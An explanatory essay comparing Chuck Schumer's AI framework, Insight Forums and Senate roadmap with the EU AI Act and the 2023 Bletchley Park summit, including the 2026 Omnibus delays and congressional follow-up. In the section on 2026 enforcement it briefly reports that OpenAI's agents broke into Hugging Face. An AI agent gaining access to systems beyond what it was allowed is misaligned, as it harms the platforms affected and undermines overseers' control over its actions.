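# Chuck Schumer's approach to AI policy compared with the EU AI Act and the Bletchley Park summit

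## The three approaches as they stood in November 2023

Chuck Schumer, a Democrat from New York, was majority leader of the United States Senate from 2021 to January 2025. In 2023 he began trying to write the country's first broad law on artificial intelligence (AI). This effort led in May 2024 to a report recommending policies to Senate committees. Also in 2023, the European Union was finishing its AI Act, a binding law that its executive had proposed in 2021, and the United Kingdom was organising the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the most advanced AI systems, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

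In November 2023 the three approaches were different kinds of things. Schumer had a plan for how senators might arrive at a law. The EU had a draft law, including fines, in its last round of negotiations. The British government had a diplomatic meeting, which could produce promises and agreed language but nothing that a court could enforce. President Joe Biden's administration, not Schumer, represented the United States abroad. It had its own AI policy and sent Vice President Kamala Harris to Bletchley.

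### Schumer's framework and forums

Schumer set out his plan on 21 June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. According to the CSIS (2023) transcript, he proposed a framework of goals for legislation and a process for writing that legislation. He named the framework SAFE Innovation. Innovation came first, as the "North Star", and SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations and explainability.

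Under security, Schumer worried that foreign adversaries or domestic groups would use American advances in AI for extortion or political upheaval. He also worried about jobs. He compared AI with globalisation, which had made the country richer but left some of its towns in decline, and said Congress had been far too slow to help. Accountability concerned the conduct of companies, and his examples included tracking children's movements, racial bias in hiring and using artists' work without payment. Foundations meant the foundations of democracy. He feared that fabricated footage of candidates could discredit elections as early as 2024, and that the Chinese Communist Party would write the world's rules for AI if the United States did not.

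Schumer called explainability perhaps the most important of the four. He wanted users to be able to find out, in simple terms, where an AI system's answer came from and why the system gave that answer rather than another. He admitted that even experts often could not explain this. He did not want to make companies reveal their algorithms, which he regarded as valuable intellectual property, so he proposed requiring them to develop a way to explain answers to ordinary users but left the method to them.

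Schumer linked his aims to the North Star with an argument about public trust. If people think AI is unsafe, he said, their fear will "stifle or even halt innovation altogether", so guardrails help innovation. This argument works well enough when safety and speed are compatible, but it gives little guidance when a safeguard would slow developers down. The speech mostly raised such matters as questions, including whether the government needed to intervene to encourage innovation at all. The framework named no regulator or penalties, and it did not say which systems the rules would cover. Schumer presented it as a set of aims, so it would be unfair to judge it as a statute, but a company reading it in 2023 could not have worked out what it would have to do.

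Schumer's second proposal was for the Senate to hold "AI Insight Forums", where developers, scientists, union leaders, civil rights advocates and sceptics would argue around a table and do "years of work in a matter of months". Congress normally prepares a law through committee hearings, in which witnesses read opening statements and each member asks questions for five minutes. Schumer thought this too slow for AI, which would "have evolved into something new" by the time Congress acted. He also thought Congress knew too little about AI. It had decades of its own legislation to build on for labour or health care, but with AI, even the experts were unsure which questions policymakers should ask. The committees would still write the bills. Schumer would lead the effort with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota.

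Asked for a timetable, Schumer declined to set a deadline but said that "months would be the proper timeline", not weeks or years. He had warned in the speech that success was not guaranteed.

The forums ran from September to December. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, recorded who attended and what they discussed.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Among the guests |
|---|---|---|
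| 13 September | Opening session | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk |
| 24 October | Innovation | Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute |
| 1 November | Workforce | Economist Daron Acemoglu; officials of five unions |
| 1 November | High-impact uses | Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan; the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition firm |
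| 8 November | Elections; privacy and liability | Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability and copyright | The actors' union, the Motion Picture Association, Spotify |
| 6 December | "Doomsday scenarios"; national security | AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell; Alex Karp of Palantir |

All nine forums were held behind closed doors, which drew more criticism than anything else about them. More than 65 senators attended the first, where they could listen but not ask questions, and the press could not enter. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". About 60 per cent of that day's guests were public figures from well-known technology companies. Later guest lists were more mixed, but not always. The 21 guests at the national security forum included two from civil society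 groups and one from a union.

The format also makes the results hard to judge from outside. Schumer reported that every guest at the first forum raised a hand when he asked whether government should regulate AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who attended the second, took this as settling that question, leaving what to regulate and how. Guests were divided on these harder questions. Some at the first forum wanted a new AI agency, while others wanted to rely on existing bodies. When the last forum ended in December, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in and say what interested them.

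### The AI Act

The EU had begun much earlier. Its executive, the European Commission, published an AI strategy in 2018 and a policy paper for public consultation in 2020, and proposed the Act itself in April 2021. The European Parliament adopted its version in June 2023, the month of Schumer's speech. The remaining stage was the trilogue, in which negotiators for the Parliament, the Commission and the Council (which represents the national governments) work out a common text. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the members who steered the Act through Parliament, said that autumn that he hoped it would become law by the end of the year, according to Roll Call's *Europe's approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US*.

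EU negotiators were still working on the AI Act when the Bletchley summit met. They reached political agreement on 8 December 2023, after a 37-hour final session. Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, announced the agreement that night in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023). The Act entered into force in August 2024, after the Parliament and the Council had formally approved the text.

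The Act's method is risk-based regulation: the more harm a use of AI could do, the stricter the rules. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes how the December text sorts AI systems:

- Systems that pose an unacceptable risk are illegal. Social scoring is one example, in which a government or company rates people by their behaviour.
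- High-risk systems are legal under strict conditions. Software for recruiting staff falls here, and its makers have to reduce risks, use good data, keep logs and documentation, and provide for human oversight.
- Some systems carry a duty of transparency. A chatbot's users should know that they are dealing with a machine.
- Everything else counts as minimal risk and carries no obligations. Spam filters belong here, as do the great majority of AI systems.

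A system's tier depends more on what people use it for than on its technology. The Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk, for example, but bans employers from using it on staff in the workplace. It also bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions.

This way of sorting suited software built for one purpose. The Commission had drafted its proposal well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and a model that can both write a screenplay and give medical advice can't be classified by a single use. The legislators therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful.

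The December agreement set fines for breaking the bans at up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, with lower ceilings for other violations and for small firms. The bans were to apply six months after the act entered into force, the rules for general-purpose models after twelve months, and most of the rest after two years. The EU's approach was the furthest along of the three, but it did not yet bind anyone in November 2023, and the Commission planned to ask companies to start complying voluntarily before the rules applied.

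### The Bletchley summit

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. Its subject was narrower than Schumer's or the EU's. The UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) said the summit would consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", and how countries could reduce them together. "Frontier AI" meant general-purpose models at or near the limit of what was then possible.

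About 150 people took part in the Bletchley Park summit. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 27 governments besides the host, including the United States and China, along with the European Commission and the United Nations. Most of the leading AI developers came, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as did the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. Universities and civil society groups made up much of the rest. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, attended in person. Biden and the leaders of France and Canada did not attend.

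The British had published five objectives for the summit in September: to reach a shared understanding of frontier risks, agree on how to keep working together, discuss what safety measures individual organisations should take, find topics for joint research, and show what good AI could do. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists the results. On the first day the countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of AI. They also backed a scientific report on frontier AI, chaired by Bengio, and planned further summits in South Korea and France.

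Participants at Bletchley were not drafting legislation, but several suggested that companies' voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course". The chair's summary lists this idea among the more ambitious policies to revisit at later meetings. Scott Nover, in *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?* for GZERO Media, thought the declaration closer to a statement of intent "than anything with teeth", while experts gave Sunak particular credit for getting China to join it. That was a real result for a meeting intended mainly to get rival governments to describe a problem in the same words.

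### The week of 30 October

On 30 October, two days before the summit, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set dozens of federal bodies to work on AI and required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. The Group of Seven large advanced economies issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers the same day. The Biden administration's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023) records Harris saying at the signing that she would leave for Britain the next day. She hoped that American domestic policy would become a model for other countries, much as Schumer had said of his own plan in June.

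Biden then told the audience that Congress still needed to act. He thanked Schumer, who was in the room, for having "developed legislation". This was generous, since Schumer's group had by then held two forums and introduced the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, a modest bill that mostly called for reports and a programme to reward people who find software flaws.

Schumer welcomed the order as "a massive step forward" but said it was not enough. He argued in *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden's Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* that executive orders are limited in what they can do, so Congress now had to "augment, expand, and cement" this one with legislation. A president can direct federal agencies to use the powers they already have, but only Congress can give them new ones. A later president can also revoke an executive order, as Donald Trump did with this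 one in January 2025.

On Tuesday 31 October, Schumer, Heinrich, Young and Rounds met Biden at the White House. They discussed how to keep an AI bill bipartisan and raise funding for research, according to Axios' *Inside Schumer's workforce and high-impact AI forums* (2023). Afterwards, Schumer repeated the point about the order: "You can't solve this problem without legislation."

On Wednesday 1 November, the day the summit opened, Schumer ran two forums in Washington. The first began at 10.30 a.m. and covered work. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks Third AI Insight Forum* (2023), he described the session as a step towards building on Biden's order with bipartisan legislation. The second began at 3 p.m. and covered AI in finance, health care and criminal justice. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who took part, told Miller that the order had not affected the discussion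 at all, because the order stayed at a high level while participants were discussing concrete problems.

In his *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks Fourth AI Insight Forum* (2023), Schumer set aside talk of "doomsday scenarios" to focus on people AI systems were already hurting, for instance through biased credit scores or faulty facial recognition. That same day, governments were meeting at Bletchley Park to discuss losing control of advanced AI. This striking contrast is weak evidence of different priorities, because Schumer had planned a separate forum on catastrophic risk, which he held five weeks later with Bengio among the guests, and participants at Bletchley said that present harms deserved the same energy as frontier ones.

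Harris announced that the United States would set up an AI safety institute, a government body to test advanced models, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *AI Orders and Summits and Forums, Oh My!* (Miller, 2023) lists it among several new American measures that the administration timed for the summit. On Thursday 2 November, Britain presented its own AI Safety Institute, and governments and companies at Bletchley agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models before release.

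## Schumer's reasons for not following Europe, and the replies

Schumer's public remarks about Europe were brief and mostly in answer to questions, and he did not say which provisions of the AI Act he disliked. Between June 2023 and May 2024 he made three complaints: no foreign proposal had gained worldwide acceptance, the EU had moved too fast, and Europeans were hostile to American technology companies. He also held that safeguards must not stifle innovation, but he said this about American law, not about Europe.

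### An American model for the world

At CSIS on 21 June 2023, Gregory Allen, who ran the think tank's AI centre, asked Schumer about the AI Act and efforts in the United Kingdom, Singapore, China and Brazil. Schumer replied that "none of them have really captured the imagination of the world". According to the CSIS transcript, he called some "negative" and most "quite quick", and said governments had already changed or withdrawn some. He did not say which descriptions fitted the EU. He said his group would write an American proposal, and "if it's good enough, the rest of the world will follow". He reasoned that the United States had the largest economy and led the world in innovation, and that most countries would like a single system.

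Other governments were already studying the EU's draft. Shortly before the first Insight Forum, Tudorache told Roll Call that the EU had for some time been talking to Japan, Australia, Canada, India, South Korea and some Latin American countries. He said these countries were deciding whether to follow the EU model and were concluding that they were "very aligned" with it. Roll Call also reported that several countries were using the EU's approach as a starting point for their own rules.

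This is some evidence against Schumer, but Tudorache was describing the influence of a law he had helped to write, and a government can consult Brussels and then legislate differently. The Act has also not become a world standard. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a Financial Times report that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI agreement in November 2026, after failing to win over President Trump.

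Schumer's prediction about an American law remains untested, because Congress passed no broad AI law for others to follow. His reasoning also supports the EU's case. If countries tend to adopt the rules of big markets, they may adopt the EU's, since the EU is also a big market and had a draft two years before Schumer announced his framework.

### "Too fast"

Schumer made his most direct criticism to reporters on 13 September 2023, after the first forum. "The EU went too fast, now they have to pull back," he said (Axios, 2023). He said American legislation would not take days or weeks, "nor should it be years". Singh (2023), in the Reuters report *US Senate's Schumer*, quotes his more general warning, "If you go too fast, you can ruin things." Singh also mentions an open letter in which more than 160 executives, at companies from Renault to Meta, said the draft Act would endanger Europe's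 competitiveness.

As a complaint about timing, this is hard to follow, because the EU had by then been working towards its law for five years, whereas Schumer wanted Congress to take only months. It makes more sense if he meant that the EU had legislated before it understood the technology. City & State's *Chuck Schumer is taking the lead on AI regulation* (2023) reports that he had cautioned against drafting a law before learning the necessary facts. In May 2024 he said that AI was "changing too quickly" to regulate easily, which Engadget's *Chuck Schumer is dropping the ball on regulating AI* contrasts with the EU's progress.

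When Tudorache visited Washington after the forum, Axios asked him about Schumer's criticism. "We didn't go back and revise," Tudorache said. He disagreed that the EU had moved too fast: "I think we moved just in time." He described nine months of consultation with technology companies large and small, academics and civil society groups, and said that the Senate was now having the conversations the EU had held three years earlier. He guessed that the American result would "not be very different from ours", though it might be more sectoral, with separate rules for fields such as health care and finance rather than a single law like the EU's. His forecast has not come true at the federal level.

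The best evidence for Schumer's view is how the EU dealt with ChatGPT. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter inside the Commission, described it to the newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung in September 2025. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* recounts that the Council was a week from finalising its version of the law when ChatGPT appeared. Legislators then came under "enormous time pressure". They added a section on general-purpose models to the nearly finished law, rather than starting a separate one, and left the risk categories unchanged. The Commission's and Parliament's terms would end in 2024, and Mazzini recalled that "everyone was keen to pass a law fast". He now doubts whether governments should regulate AI technology at all, and thinks the EU should have closed specific gaps in existing law.

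The Parliament debated whether and how the law should cover generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). According to Roll Call, some proposals would have left it out, while others would have put it in the high-risk tier. OpenAI and Google lobbied against the high-risk label. The Parliament settled on separate requirements, such as labelling AI-generated content and publishing summaries of the copyrighted data used in training.

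Schumer had complained about speed, but Allen, who had interviewed him in June, objected to how the Act sorted AI systems. He told Roll Call that AI was ceasing to be "application specific", so rules for applications would fit it badly. The two objections are related, since a Commission that had waited until 2023 would have known about ChatGPT when it drafted the law. Jerry McNerney, a former Democratic congressman who had co-chaired the Congressional AI Caucus, thought the EU had also left open whom people could sue when a generative system caused a problem.

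### What the EU postponed

The EU did pull back, about two years after Schumer said it had to. In September 2025 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and author of an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, called for the EU to suspend the Act's high-risk phase until it better understood the drawbacks. The Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

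Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, give the new timetable:

| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies can try out AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
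| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Legislators also softened some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. But the Omnibus made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The law firm Steptoe (2026) points out that the Omnibus did not delay the existing bans or the duties for general-purpose models.

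The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the changes to delays in the technical standards that would help companies comply and in the national arrangements for supervising them. These delays had made the burden "heavier than expected". This amounts to an admission that the timetable was too short, but not that the rules themselves were wrong, and legislators maintained that they were not lowering the level of protection. Schumer's charge therefore holds better for the Act's deadlines than for its contents.

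The delays also count against Mazzini's account, in which the rush after ChatGPT spoiled the law. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which had been in the Commission's draft since 2021, while the general-purpose rules that legislators added in a hurry went ahead on schedule. Silicon Continent harshly criticizes the Act but accepts that many of its faults predate the rush, including the high-risk categories and the division of enforcement among 27 countries.

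Several critics think more time will not solve the problem. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) argues that a pause only exposes design flaws unless the EU also builds in ways to adjust the law as its effects emerge. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". The University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* reports on a study by Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein, who describe the Act as a "rigidity trap". They argue that the EU spent so much political effort on its rules that adjusting them has proved harder than repealing parts of them. They prefer the American pattern, in which states mostly regulate one risk or sector at a time and can learn from one another. Their argument supports Schumer's doubts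 about the EU but not his original plan, which was also to write comprehensive legislation.

It is harder to establish whether the Act has held back European AI. Silicon Continent notes that American companies produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, Chinese companies 15 and European ones three, but none of the Act's duties applied to companies that year. The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, makes a similar point in *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* and puts more weight on fragmented capital markets, energy costs and access to talent, data and computing power. A law can still deter companies before it applies. An American entrepreneur told Silicon Continent that he would keep his AI tutoring tool out of Europe, where the Act would treat it as high-risk. The Act also bans one useful feature of such tools, inferring pupils' emotions.

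Events in 2026 gave some support to Tudorache's "just in time" claim. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Euronews wrote that this made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator" (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, according to Uuk, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. In one incident that worried EU officials, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

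If legislators had left general-purpose models for a separate law, the Commission might well have lacked these powers in 2026. It is too early to say how much the powers will achieve. In an open letter that November, several civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties depended on what companies declared about themselves, and urged the EU to develop the capacity to check those declarations.

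### Guardrails and innovation

Schumer was still making his argument about innovation and public trust on 8 May 2024, at an AI exposition in Washington. He said guardrails "cannot stand in the way of innovation", but if people came to believe that AI was unfair or would throw millions out of work, "The whole enterprise could be squashed" (Washington AI Network, *Majority Leader Chuck Schumer Interview with Tammy Haddad*, 2024).

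Schumer argued that companies could not regulate AI on their own. Speaking outside the first forum, he said some would refuse to adopt safeguards and would "bring down everybody" by seeking the lowest common denominator. "And only government can be there to put in guardrails," he said, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. Every guest at that forum had agreed that government should have a role in regulating AI, and he reported the same consensus after the second forum, in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*.

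Tudorache agreed with Schumer that AI should be regulated, based on the EU's experience with social media. He told Axios that the EU had at first relied on a voluntary code to deal with misinformation, and had learned six or seven years later that "solely with voluntary compliance you're not achieving anything".

Schumer spoke of "transformational" innovation, such as curing cancer, and "sustainable" innovation, meaning the reduction of harms such as bias and job losses. Calling safeguards a kind of innovation let him keep innovation as his North Star while asking for regulation. The two still conflicted, and he acknowledged that balancing them would be "our difficult job".

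Schumer's warning about the public has held up fairly well. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk mentions. But this backlash falls far short of halting innovation.

Some critics thought Schumer would regulate too much. After his June 2023 speech, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warned that "a lot of AI regulation could be forthcoming". It feared the end of "permissionless innovation", the policy of letting companies launch products without prior approval. Schumer had said that without guardrails the country risked a "total free-for-all". R Street answered that federal agencies already had powers over AI in areas such as consumer protection, medicines and road safety, and that courts could apply the law on negligence and defective products. It also thought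 a duty to make AI explainable would be cumbersome, because nobody can make an algorithm perfectly explainable. Schumer had asked only for an explanation that ordinary users could understand.

R Street doubted that a broad bill would pass. The more subjects a bill covers, the more interest groups have a reason to block it, and Congress had failed for years to pass even a law on driverless cars. R Street recommended narrow bills instead, on subjects such as AI in political advertising or nuclear launch systems. Schumer had moved in this direction by May 2024, when he said that the Senate would not "wait to have one huge comprehensive plan" and that election bills were almost ready.

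Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer scientist who led an informal group on AI in the House of Representatives, also worried about permission, but he was criticising the EU. He said in 2023 that anyone whose system fell outside the low-risk category would need "a permission slip from the government to use AI". He also asked whether a company that retrained a licensed system would need a new licence, Roll Call reported.

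Obernolte was speaking for himself, and Schumer said nothing so specific in his recorded remarks on Europe. The criticism is also too broad. Ordinary chatbots only have to meet transparency requirements and don't need a licence. High-risk systems need an assessment before they go on sale, but in many cases the maker does it. The question about retraining was a good one, and the final Act deals with it by requiring a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

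### "Hostile in certain ways to our tech industry"

Schumer's last remark about Europe came at the same exposition on 8 May 2024, when Tammy Haddad, head of the Washington AI Network, asked him how the United States could stay ahead of everyone else. He said Europeans were "hostile in certain ways to our tech industry", perhaps out of jealousy, and added, "We want to avoid that mistake with A.I." The rest of his answer was about international partnerships, which he said the United States should seek with almost every country except China. He said he had discussed working together on AI with Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, and wanted the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to help pay for computing.

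It is unclear what "that mistake" was. Schumer may have meant the hostility, and so been telling American lawmakers not to treat their technology companies as he thought Europeans did. But he immediately added "So we should be reaching out", which suggests that the mistake was letting other countries turn against American technology when they could have been partners. He named no European law. He may have had the AI Act in mind, since the European Parliament had approved it two months earlier, but the remark is weak evidence of what he thought about it.

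The charge of hostility has some basis. Tudorache said that the EU would regulate the most powerful models "whether the big companies like it or not", and the companies the Commission questioned about safety incidents in 2026 were American. But their models had been involved in the incidents. European executives had opposed the draft Act alongside American ones, and according to GMF, many EU officials told American state legislators visiting Brussels in December 2025 that they wanted to lighten the regulatory load.

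## What the Senate group proposed instead of an AI Act

On 15 May 2024, a week after Schumer's remark about European hostility, his group published the Senate AI roadmap. Ten of its 31 pages list the guests at the forums. The four senators, writing as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, mostly asked Senate committees to consider, explore or develop legislation in eight areas, from jobs to national security. The roadmap is not a bill, so committees could ignore its requests, and it creates no duties for companies or anyone else.

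Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, "It's the committees that do the legislating." He hoped they would get laws passed by the end of the year.

### Money

The roadmap's most definite request is for federal spending on AI outside defence to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. Schumer expected defence spending on AI to be about as large. In *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge*, Ambrose (2024) traces the $32 billion figure to a 2021 proposal by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission had estimated that agencies spent about $1 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2020, and proposed doubling the amount every year for five years. Actual spending in 2023 was about $3 billion, so the senators were asking for roughly ten times as much. Congress had capped spending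 for the next two years, so the group proposed emergency funding.

Some news reports understated the request, which is "per year" in the roadmap's text. Jalonick (2024), in an Associated Press report, put it at $32 billion "over the next three years", and Nover, in *Chuck Schumer's light-touch plan for AI*, gave the same period.

Most of the money would go to research, including chip design, shared computing for academics and prize-style "grand challenges". Some would pay for safety work, such as AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the AI safety institute that Harris had announced at the time of the Bletchley summit. The group also wanted to help local election offices prepare for AI.

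### The policy requests

The roadmap is firmest on privacy. It supports "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law", which should limit how much personal data companies collect, give consumers rights over that data and cover data brokers, the firms that trade in it. The group was also fairly direct about child sexual abuse material, asking committees to make sure existing protections cover images generated by AI.

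In the roadmap's elections passage, the Senate group asked committees and companies to advance watermarking and other ways of showing where content came from, and asked companies to put protections in place before the November vote. Some readers thought the group had asked for more. Nover, for example, lists legislation to curb election deepfakes (fabricated but realistic footage) among the roadmap's suggestions, but the elections passage proposes no ban. Schumer himself went further that day by backing three bipartisan election bills in the Senate Rules Committee.

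For decisions about people's jobs, homes or credit, the group relied mainly on existing consumer protection and civil rights law. It asked committees to look for gaps and, "if necessary", place "case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses of AI", such as testing or transparency. This resembles the AI Act's high-risk tier, but the roadmap does not specify which uses are high-risk or what the makers of those systems would have to do. A separate passage on long-term risk suggests rules based on what models can do.

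The plan had softened considerably, as its treatment of explainability shows. In June 2023, Schumer wanted to require companies to make their AI systems explainable. Eleven months later, the roadmap asked committees "to explore if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary". The change may be partly due to Schumer's need for two Republicans to sign the roadmap, and partly to the technical difficulty of explaining AI systems.

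The differences from the AI Act are plainest side by side:

| | Senate AI roadmap | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binding, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Who enforces | Existing agencies, under existing law | National authorities, and the Commission for general-purpose models |
| Bans | Asks committees to consider banning social scoring and to review other uses | Social scoring, emotion recognition of staff at work, most real-time facial recognition by police in public places |
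| Public money | At least $32 billion a year outside defence | No spending target |

The AI Act bans social scoring, while the roadmap only asks committees to consider a ban. The senators presented a ban as a way to set the United States apart from the Chinese Communist Party. They named no other use of AI that they wanted to outlaw, so the agreement is limited. The last row of the table is a little unfair to the EU, which funds AI research through other programmes and would not normally put a budget in a product law.

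### Schumer's defence and the verdicts

Schumer defended the absence of rules in an interview with the New York Times. He said AI was very hard to regulate because it was "changing too quickly", and added, "We didn't want to rush this." This was consistent with his earlier complaint that the EU had gone too fast, but less consistent with his floor speech of 15 May, in which he named urgency as one of the group's three principles and warned, "The longer we wait, the bigger the gap becomes."

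Lazzaro (2024), in *Senate AI group punts on regulation*, pointed out that the group was in a hurry to spend. She thought proposing rules after a year of work "would hardly feel like rushing", with an election months away and the EU's law already approved. She also noted the senators had formed their group because AI did not fit within any one committee, and then handed the job back to the committees. Schumer's answer has some force for rules about the technology itself, since the EU had to revise its draft after ChatGPT was released. But it is a poor reason to delay a privacy law, which the group supported and which depends much less on how the next model works.

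*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected reactions, and nearly all those from civil society groups were negative. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic" and the proposals "no substitute for enforceable law". They wanted companies to have to show that a product is safe before releasing it. They also feared that much of the $32 billion would go to the large companies that own AI infrastructure.

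Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a guest at the first forum, was milder. She called the roadmap "a first small step" and liked its support for privacy, but thought its focus on innovation overshadowed the harm AI could do in housing, health care and criminal justice. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a guest at the second forum, found only "superficial lip service" to civil rights and accountability. He objected that the senators had not built on Biden's executive order, although Schumer had promised in 2023 to expand it.

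Danny Hague of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Nover that the senators probably knew they had little time, and that regulatory agencies and the committees overseeing them could already "act on AI quickly". He did not see the roadmap as a decision to leave AI alone. An agency can, for example, apply discrimination law to hiring software without a new statute. But it cannot impose duties that no statute supports, as Schumer had argued about Biden's order, and its priorities can change with the president. After Trump won in November 2024, *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour* (Roll Call, 2024) reported that policy analysts expected bias to matter less and industry's wishes to matter more.

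Industry was happier with the roadmap. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, who had also attended the first forum, commended it and said IBM would "help bring this roadmap to life". Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was glad that the senators had not called for a single federal AI agency. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought Congress was learning from Europe, which had "plunged into a stringent regulatory regime" and now feared it would never catch up with the American economy. None of the Act's duties yet applied in May 2024, so her assessment was based more on Europe's fears than on the law's effects.

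The fullest comparison came from Ronan Murphy, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He saw a "deep difference between the US and EU approaches to tech policy", and thought each side lacked what the other had. The United States was funding research but had passed hardly any major technology law in years. The EU wrote rules that other countries copied but was falling behind in productivity. He suggested that it use its Covid recovery fund to invest in AI. Murphy overstated the Act when he wrote that it "bans facial recognition applications", since it bans only some of them, but his main point does not depend on this. He called the roadmap "an American plan for an American audience", which is a serious criticism because Schumer had hoped the rest of the world would follow it.

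### What Congress did with it

After the roadmap appeared, Schumer called in the committee chairs and urged them to send bills to the full Senate. In June 2024 a single Republican blocked the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. The Senate passed it unanimously in July, but the House did not take it up that year. The Rules Committee had approved all three election bills on the day of the roadmap's release, but when Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, brought two of them to the floor that summer, opponents blocked both. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts*, Schumer said he hoped to "find a path forward".

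According to Axios (2024), supporters hoped to attach several AI bills to legislation that Congress had to pass, but a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas, held out. One bill would have established the AI safety institute in law. It had support from both parties and from industry, and its co-sponsors included Todd Young, one of the roadmap's Republican authors. Cruz saw such bills as an extension of Biden's regulatory approach. In committee, he proposed replacing the institute bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order and anything like it, but no other senator supported him.

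In December Schumer said that he and the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had agreed to finish AI legislation that year, but that Senate Republicans had backed out after the election. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame Schumer. They had asked him in June 2023 to hold the meetings in public, and they argue that his refusal left voters and the press with little understanding of the bills or the need for them. That lack of understanding may have weakened the pressure on Congress, but it does not explain Cruz's objections, which were to Biden's policies. The forums were also not wholly secret, since the roadmap links to written statements from guests.

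Republicans controlled both chambers from January 2025, so Schumer could no longer decide what the Senate voted on. He compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a model with the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and asked for more bipartisan work on AI. Congress passed some narrow measures in 2025, though none resembled the EU AI Act. The TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with explicit images, including those made with AI, that people share online without the subject's consent. The annual defence act included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI.

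The larger fight in 2025 was over whether states could regulate AI while Congress did not. President Trump's main budget bill originally included a ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99–1 to remove in July. Because nearly every senator voted for removal, the result doesn't show what Schumer in particular wanted. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reports that House Republican leaders tried again through the defence bill in December, at Trump's request. That attempt also failed, and Trump signed an order under which states could lose federal funding if their AI laws conflicted with national policy.

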